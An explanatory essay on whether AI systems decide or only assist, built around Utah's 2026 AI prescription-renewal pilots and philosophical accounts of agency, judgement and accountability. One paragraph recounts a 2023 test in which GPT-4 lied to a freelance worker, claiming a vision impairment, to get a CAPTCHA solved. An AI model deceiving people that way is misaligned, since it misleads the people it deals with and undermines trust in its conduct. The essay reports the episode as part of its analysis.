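# Can AI systems make consequential decisions, or only assist human judgement?

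## The dispute, its terms, and Utah's AI prescribing trials

In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced that an artificial intelligence (AI) system would renew prescriptions for some of its residents. Doctronic, a health technology company, built the system, and the state waived several of its rules on who may practise medicine so that the company could test it. Doctors, lawyers and officials have since disagreed about whether the system makes medical decisions or only produces outputs while a person decides, either a doctor at the company or whoever wrote the system's rules. The same disagreement arises over software that refuses a loan, shortlists job applicants or spends a user's money. It is partly about the meaning of words, chiefly "decision", and partly about checkable facts, such as how often reviewing doctors change the system's output.

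### How Doctronic's system renews a prescription

To renew a prescription, a resident visits Doctronic's website, proves who they are, confirms that they are in Utah, chooses a medicine and pays $4. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in the journal JAMA Health Forum, reports that the service covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The service excludes controlled substances and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, pain drugs, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injectables.

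The chatbot looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's medical history. It must check for new side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and whether the medicine still works, according to the state's Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). If it finds no problem, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new medicine or change a dose. It must pass the case to a physician when the request falls outside its guidelines, the case is clinically complex or the information conflicts. A patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients whose requests the system does not approve can have a free video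 visit.

Doctors' involvement shrinks in phases. In Phase One a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In Phase Two the system sends renewals itself and physicians look at them soon afterwards. In Phase Three physicians check a random sample. It is therefore a little too strong to call the later renewals unreviewed, although most of those in Phase Three would take effect without any doctor ever looking at them. The agreement originally ended Phase One after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* records a change: each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. (Press reports had described the threshold that way since January.)

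As far as public statements show, Doctronic has not left Phase One. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, said that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Origo, still described a doctor's approval as compulsory for each renewal. The number of requests also suggests that Doctronic remains in Phase One. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and published by the public broadcaster KUER. There were 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If the threshold counts completed requests, at most two groups of medicines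 can have reached 250 by then. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision from the office. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic wrote about the service in the present tense.

### Early results and the medical board's objection

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state has released for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or six to seven of every hundred cases overall, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought the caution was right in 69% of these and excessive in 31%.

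Doctronic has since claimed 97% agreement, but Nonalgorithmic points to 13 renewals with safety flags where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. It also notes that the state has only now begun to check the company's numbers, with ten volunteer clinicians. The newer figures and the five-month figures probably count different things, since a system that recommends renewal in 72% of cases but completes about a quarter of requests must be losing many people during the process. Disagreement with the AI also has to be compared with how often reviewers disagree with one another, and state officials told the medical board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, that the two rates are the same.

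A much higher number circulated at the launch. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, which the company had itself reviewed. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quotes the same result together with its companion: the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Both can be true, because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. But urgent care is a different task from renewal. A patient with a sore throat brings a new complaint, whereas the danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last visit and the patient does not mention it, or does not know. The 99.2% says little about how well the system catches that. (What a trial of a few hundred cases can prove at all is a matter for a later section.)

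The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot after the state had agreed to it. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that refills should be left to licensed practitioners because each one "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". At a meeting in March, several members had called the pilot essentially practising medicine without a license, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

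The state refused the next day, saying that the pilot was in Phase One, where a physician reviews every refill decision. That addresses concerns about how the pilot was running in April 2026, but not concerns about Phases Two and Three, which are the pilot's main purpose. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes the better argument that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition. If so, the board was comparing the AI with a reassessment that many patients do not get. The memorandum concedes that precise national data on the depth of review are limited.

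### The three pilots of October 2026

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Much like Doctronic's app, August AI's will refill existing prescriptions for stable adults after checking pharmacy records and screening for drug interactions and suicidality. Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor disorders and then draft home exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health's app goes furthest because it issues first-time prescriptions.

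Nolla treats mild to moderate acne in adults. The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history; the software scores the severity and picks a treatment from eight topical medicines. Certain facts trigger what the agreement calls a hard stop, meaning that the system must block the request or hand it to a physician. Pregnancy is one, severe acne another. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage, and Holland & Knight the form of review:

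| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians review every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 | The app sends prescriptions; physicians review all of them afterwards, weekly |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians check at least 10% each month |

To move up a stage, Nolla must show that the app's prescriptions agreed with the reviewing physicians' determinations at least 95% of the time and that the app missed no hard stops. On 100 prescriptions, that allows five disagreements. The stricter limit on missed hard stops fits the risks, since a poor choice between two creams leaves a patient with some weeks of redness, while a missed pregnancy could do far more harm. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses the autonomous pathway and returns every case to physician review.

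### Two descriptions of the same events

Utah's officials use the language of both decision-making and assistance. The state's project page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, calls routine renewals "administrative work". The letter to the medical board requires the same system to make an assessment that "mirrors human clinical decision-making". To reassure the public, the state spoke of "keeping clinicians at the center of care", as MeriTalk SLG reported.

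The company has also described the AI's role inconsistently. Adam Oskowitz, its co-founder, told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a comparison that only makes sense if the two do the same job. After the board's letter, a spokesperson stressed "physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, however, states that its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a regulated profession.

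Lawyers mostly used verbs that credit the AI with making decisions. Holland & Knight wrote that the October pilots "directly authorize AI-powered decision-making in patient care". Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the AI as prescribing "without human intervention", which was not true of Phase One. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* uses both weaker and stronger verbs within two sentences, describing the system first as participating in renewals and then as legally issuing them.

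Loose wording explains some of this, but the state's answers to the public also show a substantive disagreement. The office says that a licensed physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Approval through a protocol means that a doctor endorsed a set of rules at some earlier date, and the system then applied them to a patient the doctor may never have heard of. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, was blunter, saying, according to HealthDay, that each prescription will carry a clinician's name though no person writes it. In its simplest form, the dispute is over whether the named clinician decided anything about that patient. The name also determines who can be sued, which is a separate matter.

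### Language models, AI agents and the path to an outcome

Many of the systems in this dispute contain a language model, which is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Surrounding software picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting its numbers so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. They then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and on problems where a program can check the result. The output is always a string of tokens, so an output such as "renew for 90 days" affects no one until a person or other software acts on it.

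In software, an AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets its outputs change something outside the conversation. It needs tools, a loop and permissions. The program provides the tools by recognising certain outputs as requests, such as a search of a pharmacy database, carrying them out and adding the results to the text. The loop runs the model again on those results so that it can request another step. Permissions are the accounts and credentials that determine what the tools can access or change. A model that serves as a research assistant when it can read a database becomes a concern for licensing boards when it can transmit prescriptions. Doctronic's system has been called both a chatbot and an autonomous agent, but neither label shows which steps are performed by a language model and which by fixed rules, which can block a prescription as effectively as a model can.

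Between a patient's data and a filled prescription lie four steps, and much of the quarrel over Utah comes from running them together.

*Prediction* is an estimate of something unknown, say the probability p that another 90 days of a drug will harm this patient.

*Recommendation* turns the estimated risk of harm, p, into a favoured option, which requires values as well as facts. Suppose an uninterrupted supply has a value of B, harm has a value of −H, and withholding the prescription has a value of zero. Renewal is then worthwhile when (1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently when p < B/(B + H). If harm weighs 19 times as much as the benefit, the cut-off is 5%; if it weighs 99 times as much, the cut-off is 1%. A patient with a 3% risk would get a renewal under the first cut-off but be sent to a doctor under the second, even though the predicted risk is the same. Few real systems state this calculation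 explicitly, but any rule for when to renew and when to escalate implies a weighing of benefit against harm that somebody chose.

*Selection* is choosing one of the available outcomes. *Execution* is putting that choice into effect, as when an order goes to the pharmacy and the pharmacist fills it.

In Phase One, Doctronic's system predicts and recommends, and a physician selects, or at least can. In Phase Two, the system also selects. Delegation means letting a system's selection take effect without a person first approving that case. Utah has agreed to this in principle but, as far as is publicly known, has not yet practised it with Doctronic. The boundary between assistance and delegation is not entirely clear, though, because the physician in Phase One relies largely on information the AI gathered. If the chatbot never asked a question, the answer is missing from the physician's review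 too.

Here, "selection" means producing one of several possible outcomes, and it implies nothing about minds or responsibility. Even a thermostat selects in this sense. The disputed word is "decision". A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a decision about treatment, credit, work, benefits or liberty, though statutes define the category differently. Even routine prescription refills qualify. Doctronic's list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and both require blood tests for safe use.

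### Three views

On the first view, deciding requires a mind that understands what is at stake, so an AI system only produces outputs, however good they are. On the second, deciding requires answerability, meaning that a decision belongs to someone others can demand reasons from, blame, correct or penalize. On the third, deciding depends on what a system does and how it responds when circumstances change, and AI systems already do it, some much more fully than others.

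Some of this no experiment could settle. But each view also leans on claims about how AI systems and the people around them behave, and there the evidence can help:

- How often do human reviewers change an AI recommendation, and do they change the ones that are wrong?
- On the same task, do AI systems make more errors than people, and are the errors of the same kind?
- How often do language models state falsehoods with confidence, and does their stated confidence track their accuracy?
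- Can a system recognise a case that it should not settle, and pass it on?
- Do high scores on capability tests show judgement, the ability to weigh considerations that no rule ranks, or something narrower?
- When a delegated selection goes wrong, can the person affected find anyone with both the knowledge to explain it and the power to put it right?

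## The view that deciding requires a mind

People who hold that only beings with minds can decide see AI systems much as they see a pocket calculator, which does long division more reliably than an accountant but has no mind. They can accept that Doctronic's system might pick the right outcome more often than a tired doctor would and still deny that it decides anything, because they don't think accuracy makes an output a decision.

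Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* defines a decision as "a state of mind and a choice between alternative actions", which fits the view that deciding requires a mind. The decision comes before the action and can exist without it. A loan officer who decides to refuse an application has still decided if her computer crashes before she can send the letter. In Babushkina's own example, someone must choose whether to adopt an animal that she cannot see. She has only an image classifier's estimate of how likely the animal is to be a dog and not a wolf, and she does not know that the classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. The classifier supplies the estimate, but she has to decide whether it is a good enough reason to take the animal home to her family.

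If a decision is a state of mind, a prescription renewal that arrives at the pharmacy proves that something selected an option and carried it out, but not that anyone decided. Defenders of this view give four arguments that the AI system did not decide, and a reader can accept one without the others.

### Acting for a reason

The standard philosophical account of action comes from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, this account holds that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. In Davidson's early version, a reason consists of a desire and a belief. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light in the hall and believes the switch will provide it. If the light also alerts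 a burglar, she did so unintentionally, but alerting him is still her action because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

Davidson added that the belief and the desire must cause the action, and in the right way. His example is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the fall, but he does not drop the man on purpose.

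Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. To decide is to settle on an action for a reason.
2. Settling on an action for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. Language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.
4. So a language model that outputs "renew for 90 days" has not decided to renew.

Most of the disagreement is over the third step. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, defended it in May 2026 at a symposium organised by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that she described current models as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and warned against treating their resemblance to agents as evidence of agency.

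Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the reasons in detail. The beliefs and intentions they require of a speaker can be implicit, since a child can speak perfectly well without any explicit thoughts about meaning. They define an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to things in some domain and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things, and an implicit intention as a connection from such units to behaviour. For example, someone who says that a bat is stuck in the window has one concept of the flying animal and another of the sports equipment, and the concept that led her to speak determines what she said.

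They argue that language models lack even this. A model receives each token as a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. The network then operates only on numbers, and the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans. Training adjusts it to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which. A New Yorker who explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers something about the F train, but they argue that a language model has no such memory and can use only the probabilities of the next token.

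The best objection to Hattiangadi and Schoubye starts from their own definition, which specifies what role a state has to play but not what it has to be made of. The standard theory is similar, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as requiring "the right functional organization". Researchers can therefore look inside a model to investigate whether it has implicit beliefs, and the details do not all favour Hattiangadi and Schoubye. The word "bat" has the same number in every context only when it enters the network. Each layer then mixes information from the surrounding tokens into the numbers for that word, so after a few layers "bat" is represented differently when it means the animal in a cave than when it means the bat on a cricket field.

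Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had a model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that an internal pattern for Texas became active as an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, patterns for possible rhyme words were active before it began the second line, and suppressing one of those patterns changed the words leading up to the rhyme. These patterns stand for something and also cause the output, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye asked for. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet conditions from several leading theories of representation. They are less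 sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that desires and intentions would also require.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a community could write exactly the sentences English speakers write but mean wildly different things by them. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same numbers inside as one trained on English, so nothing in those numbers makes the Texas pattern about Texas. In their view, the model also cannot borrow the meaning from the people who wrote its training data, because borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as those people did. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using the name to refer to the emperor.

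The imagined community is a good reason not to read meanings directly from a model's internals, but the argument seems to prove too much, because the same pattern of firing in a human brain could in principle have arisen in a differently arranged world. If human thoughts about Texas are about Texas because of a causal link to the place, often only through what other people have said, the question is whether a model has the right kind of link. Many current models also process photographs and query live databases, so a claim about what text alone can provide no longer covers them.

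The evidence from inside models is also less solid than the Texas example suggests. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal states to beliefs or intentions are too fragile to settle the matter and need grounding in behaviour. That weakens the case for machine beliefs, but it does little to support Hattiangadi, who holds that behaviour cannot establish intentional states either.

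Better evidence about how a model produces its outputs could refute the argument from intentional states, but greater accuracy alone could not, since the wrong kind of process can still produce an accurate output. So far, the evidence that models have something like beliefs and short-range plans is stronger than the evidence that they have anything like desires. A defender of the argument can also require consciousness, as Rehak (2025) does in *AI Narrative Breakdown* by listing a conscious moment of decision among the requirements of agency. No gain in capability could refute this version, but it rests on a premise that nobody can currently check, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine.

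### Something at stake

Anscombe and Davidson took adult human beings as their model. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that this makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain, such as an insect's search for food. The insect seems to do something, though few people would say it reasons from premises to a conclusion. Other philosophers start from simple organisms and reach a different reason for denying that AI systems decide, which is that nothing matters to these systems.

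Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, compared the definitions of an agent then current in AI, robotics and biology. The common core, they found, was a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions from this:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because a person finds it useful to group them.
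- *Normativity*: things can go well or badly for the system itself, and it regulates what it does accordingly.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is a source of its activity and does not merely undergo what happens. A gliding bird qualifies even though the wind does most of the work, because the bird steers with small movements of its wings.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and because it must keep rebuilding itself, sugar is good for it and poison is bad. It moves towards more sugar, which sustains the metabolism that moves it.

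Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions for agency to ChatGPT. It fails on individuality because engineers and data centres maintain it. It is hard even to say whether the individual would be the text passing through, the trained operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the task. It fails on normativity because its developers supply the measure of error used in training, and a bad answer does not put the system at risk of falling apart. They are less categorical about asymmetry. A prompt starts the process, but a model that works from its own earlier output, with tools and a memory, steers itself to some extent. If only agents can decide, and only systems that meet all three conditions are agents, then current language models do not decide.

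The bacterium is also a problem for this view. If it counts as an agent and Doctronic's system does not, agency in this sense has little to do with what a patient wants from someone deciding about her medicine. Having something at stake can even disqualify a person from deciding. Judges must withdraw from cases in which they have money or family at risk, and people still regard their replacements' rulings as decisions even though the replacements have nothing to lose.

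Barandiaran could answer that the replacement judge is still a living being for whom things go well or badly, and so can care about reaching the right verdict. In his account, human agency involves more than metabolism. People are also networks of habits that keep themselves going by being exercised, and a person who thinks of herself as a good judge has norms that come from that identity. He could add that a system to which nothing matters cannot care about the litigants. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on caring rather than self-maintenance, and the three conditions do not show that caring about somebody else's welfare depends on having to maintain oneself.

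A chatbot that never erred would still not be a product of its own activity, so greater accuracy does not answer this argument. A different design might. Barandiaran and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the organisation they describe "is not restricted to living organisms", and Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces it in stages from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. A robot that found its own energy, repaired itself and depended on its learned habits to keep functioning might fit one of those stages. At the Montreal consortium's symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning (training by reward), said that systems trained this way already have rudiments of all three features, within goals and boundaries that their designers specify.

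Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a language model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, and they took this as a sign that it lacks norms. Models trained to reason at length now often stop in the middle of a solution and correct themselves unprompted. Barandiaran would presumably say that developers rewarded them for doing so. That is true, but it changes the objection from one about what the model does to one about where the norms come from.

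### Judgement and calculation

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist. Rehak recounts that it inserted users' words into ready-made questions or gave stock replies such as "Please go on", and that Weizenbaum was astonished when people credited it with empathy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. He wrote that a computer can decide, because deciding is a kind of computation that people can program, but that choosing takes judgement, and human judgement grows out of a human life. Most people on his side of the dispute deny that computers decide, whereas Weizenbaum would have agreed that Doctronic's system decides but denied that it chooses.

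In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is skilled calculation with representations. Judgment, for Smith, requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about, including a readiness to give them up when they do not fit it. Suppose a man asks for a refill of his heart failure drug, reports no new symptoms, and mentions in passing that he now sleeps in his armchair. A questionnaire has no place to record where he sleeps, but a good doctor would pause before approving the refill, because people whose heart failure is getting worse often cannot breathe comfortably lying down.

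The philosopher Ruth Chang has given a more exact argument that some choices are beyond calculation. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates it with a person choosing between working as a musician and working as an accountant. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accountancy more security, and neither seems better overall. If the two jobs were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary improves that job without making it clearly better than the job in music, so the original options were not equal. Chang calls options *on a par* when neither is better and they are not equal.

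When options are on a par, there is no right answer. Chang argues that the chooser can still choose rationally by committing herself to one of them, and so becoming, for example, someone who puts art before security. The commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. Calculation cannot settle the choice, because it finds the option that existing reasons favour, and here they favour neither.

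By contrast, parity cannot arise under the cut-off rule for renewing a drug, because the rule puts everything on one scale, where a small improvement always breaks a tie. If harm weighs 19 times as much as the benefit, renewing and not renewing are tied for a patient with a risk of exactly 5%. Raising the benefit by 1% moves the cut-off to about 5.05%, so the rule then favours renewal.

One objection to Chang is that the example may show only that the person does not know which career is better, or that "better overall" is vague. Defenders of parity reply that the choice would remain hard even for someone who knew every relevant fact about both lives.

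A more serious problem is that Kozlovski claims too little to show that AI cannot decide. He says that an algorithm for hard choices would be easy to build, but that people who used it would lose the chance to shape who they are. That is a good reason not to hand over the choice of a career or a spouse, but it does not show that the system is unable to choose. It also does not apply to every consequential decision. Kozlovski argues that high stakes alone do not rule out delegation, since people already let AI systems settle loan eligibility, trade shares and drive.

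Parity matters more when someone writes the rules. There may well be no single right answer to whether a harm should count 19 or 99 times as much as a benefit, but somebody has to commit to a figure. When officials publish a threshold, people can see that choice and dispute it. If a language model weighs the case without an explicit threshold, the weighting depends on its training and instructions, and perhaps no person ever chose it. Chang's argument is strongest in this case, though it is more an objection to badly designed systems than to AI as such.

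Of the four arguments, this one makes the clearest predictions about behaviour. If AI systems only reckon, they should miss the armchair when it appears in no rule, accept questions that rest on a false assumption, and carry on when they ought to stop. If they cannot commit themselves, their hard choices should not hold from one occasion to the next. There is something in the last prediction. A model that recommends music in one conversation may recommend accountancy in another, because each conversation starts afresh and the output is partly random. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat this kind of inconsistency as evidence against intentions. But a developer can give the model a record of its past choices and tell it to stay consistent with them, and a language model trained on medical texts may well ask about the armchair. (How well systems do on tests of judgement comes later.)

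Suppose machines came to do all of this reliably. A defender of the argument could still say they were only imitating judgement, but would need another reason for saying so, such as that they lacked intentions or had nothing at stake. A large enough gain in capability would refute the argument as a claim about what machines can do. Weizenbaum's own conclusion would still stand, because it was a moral one. He thought people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers could do them.

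### Borrowed goals

The remaining argument, and the one people outside philosophy are most likely to give, is that the machine only does what somebody set it up to do. Rehak develops it in full, arguing that agency requires an intention of one's own and that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. They behave deterministically unless developers build in randomness, which is itself the developers' decision. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers or operators change it, as they would any other tool. Rehak concludes that the outcomes result mainly from design decisions, and that calling the system an agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that use it for their own ends.

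Several speakers at the 2026 symposium made similar arguments. According to Facal, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre granted that AI agents interact with and adapt to their surroundings, but said they lack self-directedness because people assign their goals. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's view that natural things have their purposes within them, while artefacts get theirs from a maker.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned at the same event against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, who are also shaped by outside influences such as biology and upbringing. Nobody chooses to want food or to fear falling, and few people choose their first language or the ideas of success they absorb from their parents. If goals that came from outside could never support a decision, people could not make decisions either.

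Employment is an even closer comparison. A bank tells its loan officer to lend profitably and within the law. She did not set those goals and may not share them, but people still say she decides which applicants get loans. Managers at a clinic may tell a covering doctor to clear the queue of prescription refills, but giving that instruction does not mean they decide each refill.

The usual answer is that the loan officer can reject her instructions. She can argue against them, resign, or come to agree with them for reasons of her own. On this version of the argument, a goal can come from someone else as long as the one who pursues it can examine it and make it her own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of persons makes this idea more specific. He argued that a person has desires about her own desires, so she can want not to be moved by her wish to please the boss. Current AI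 systems do sometimes refuse instructions, and developers train some models to criticise and revise their answers against written principles. But the developers wrote those principles and can change them in the next version without asking the model.

This is a real difference between the system and the loan officer, but it is one of degree, and people raised under strict indoctrination are closer to the system than most people are. More capable systems could reduce the difference. If an AI system could reconsider its aims over months, give reasons for changing them and keep to the change, getting its first aims from a company would matter no more than a doctor getting hers from her parents. It would still be true that people started the process, but that would no longer show that the system does not decide.

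Rehak's conclusion also conflates deciding how a system works with deciding what it does in a particular case. Designers do the first, but they may not know what the system will do in a given case. In a well-known test from 2023, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and it told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers who set the task had not written that lie. Or suppose that, because a system's output is partly random, a borderline refill request comes out as "renew" in seven runs out of ten. The developers who chose the degree of randomness did not choose which three patients in ten would have to see a doctor.

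It is therefore easier to say that designers are responsible for an outcome than that they decided it, at least if a decision is a state of mind. Suppose Doctronic reaches the phase where most renewals take effect without a person seeing them, and the system renews one woman's thyroid drug for another 90 days. On the view that deciding requires a mind, the system did not decide to renew it. The managers decided to run the service and a doctor approved its protocol, but neither thought about her. Renewing her prescription would be like alerting the burglar, something people brought about by doing something else on purpose, and nobody would have decided that she should keep taking the drug.

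## The view that deciding requires someone who can answer for it

If that renewal harms the woman, she will want somebody to explain it and put it right, and hearing that nobody decided it will not comfort her. Some people consider this the central issue. They accept that an AI system may select outcomes well, but they see deciding as a role whose holder must answer for the decision, and they think a machine cannot fill it.

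The best-known statement of this view comes from a page of IBM training material dated 1979, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". IBM's website now quotes the line at the top of an article, Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025). The page's origin is obscure. Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025) traces the image of it to a post from February 2017. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM's archivists could not find another copy.

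### The missing premise

The page gives one premise and a conclusion, and something has to connect them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Only those whom others can hold accountable may make management decisions.
3. So a computer must not make management decisions.

The page leaves out the middle step, a rule about who may decide. Such a rule has a point only if computers could otherwise decide, just as a ban on children driving assumes that some children could drive. Reaching the stronger conclusion that computers *cannot* decide requires changing "may" in the rule to "can".

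The stronger rule has some appeal, because some decisions depend on holding a role. A spectator may see a foul more clearly than the referee, but only the referee can award a penalty. But someone can hold a role without being accountable. Jurors in an English or American criminal trial give no reasons for their verdict, and nobody can punish them for an honest mistake, yet convicting someone is plainly a decision. Defenders can reply that jurors are still people we could sensibly ask for reasons, even if the law protects them from having to give any. On this view, answerability depends on what sort of being is deciding, not on whether there is a complaints procedure.

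Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, disputes the page's stated premise. He argues that people hold computers to much higher standards than they hold one another, and can monitor and correct them more invasively. He imagines a company that kills and replaces all 20 million of its employees because a few of them gave bad advice. That would be monstrous, but it is roughly what a developer does when it retires a faulty model. A computer escapes only social punishment, which Masley regards as a means to an end. He is right about correction, but correcting a machine does not make it answer to other people for a decision, as a person does.

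### Giving reasons and defending them

In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson described two ways of relating to someone. People taking the participant stance treat one another as able to explain themselves, and respond to what others do with resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. People taking the objective stance treat someone or something as a thing to manage, repair or avoid. A patient whose doctor renewed a drug without looking at her blood test may resent it and demand an explanation. If the clinic's printer produces the wrong label, she will want it fixed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it. Facal reports that at the Montreal symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel argued that ordinary social life depends on treating others as capable of explanation, apology and accountability.

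Marion Korosec-Serfaty argued that professional judgement involves more than producing suitable outputs, because it is an activity that a person can justify and defend. On this account, a doctor who renews a heart drug takes on an obligation to justify that decision. If a colleague or the medical board asks why she ignored a high potassium result, she needs an answer, and a bad answer counts against her.

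A language model also gives reasons when asked, and it apologises readily. A patient may even persuade it that it was wrong. But the reasons it gives are more generated text and may not describe how it arrived at the renewal. And unless the developer has arranged for the correction to carry over, the system will have the same fault when the next patient uses it. A patient who wants a lasting change has to persuade people at the company.

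### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone may be owed a human decision even if they will never need an explanation. Doctors and judges have duties to particular people because of their roles. Those people are entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect owed to anyone simply as a moral agent. Susienka argues that showing this respect in a grave case takes a human being who understands what the outcome will mean for the person's life, endorses it as their own judgement and communicates it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability. A prison sentence would therefore wrong the defendant if only a machine arrived at it, even if every expert would have approved it.

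Greater accuracy could not answer this argument. Susienka adds that people who hand over their decisions also lose something. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her must keep asking whether the law is any good, while an official who passes on an AI system's output does not have to.

The argument is strongest for her own examples, a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. It is much weaker for a thyroid refill, and she claims a right to a human decision only in "at least some high-stakes cases", leaving the public to debate which. It also condemns a good deal of human practice. A covering clinician who rushes through a queue of refill requests bears hardly any moral weight either. Susienka would agree that a signature is not enough, since she doubts that people with the power to override an AI system would often use it. (How often they do is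 a question for a later section.)

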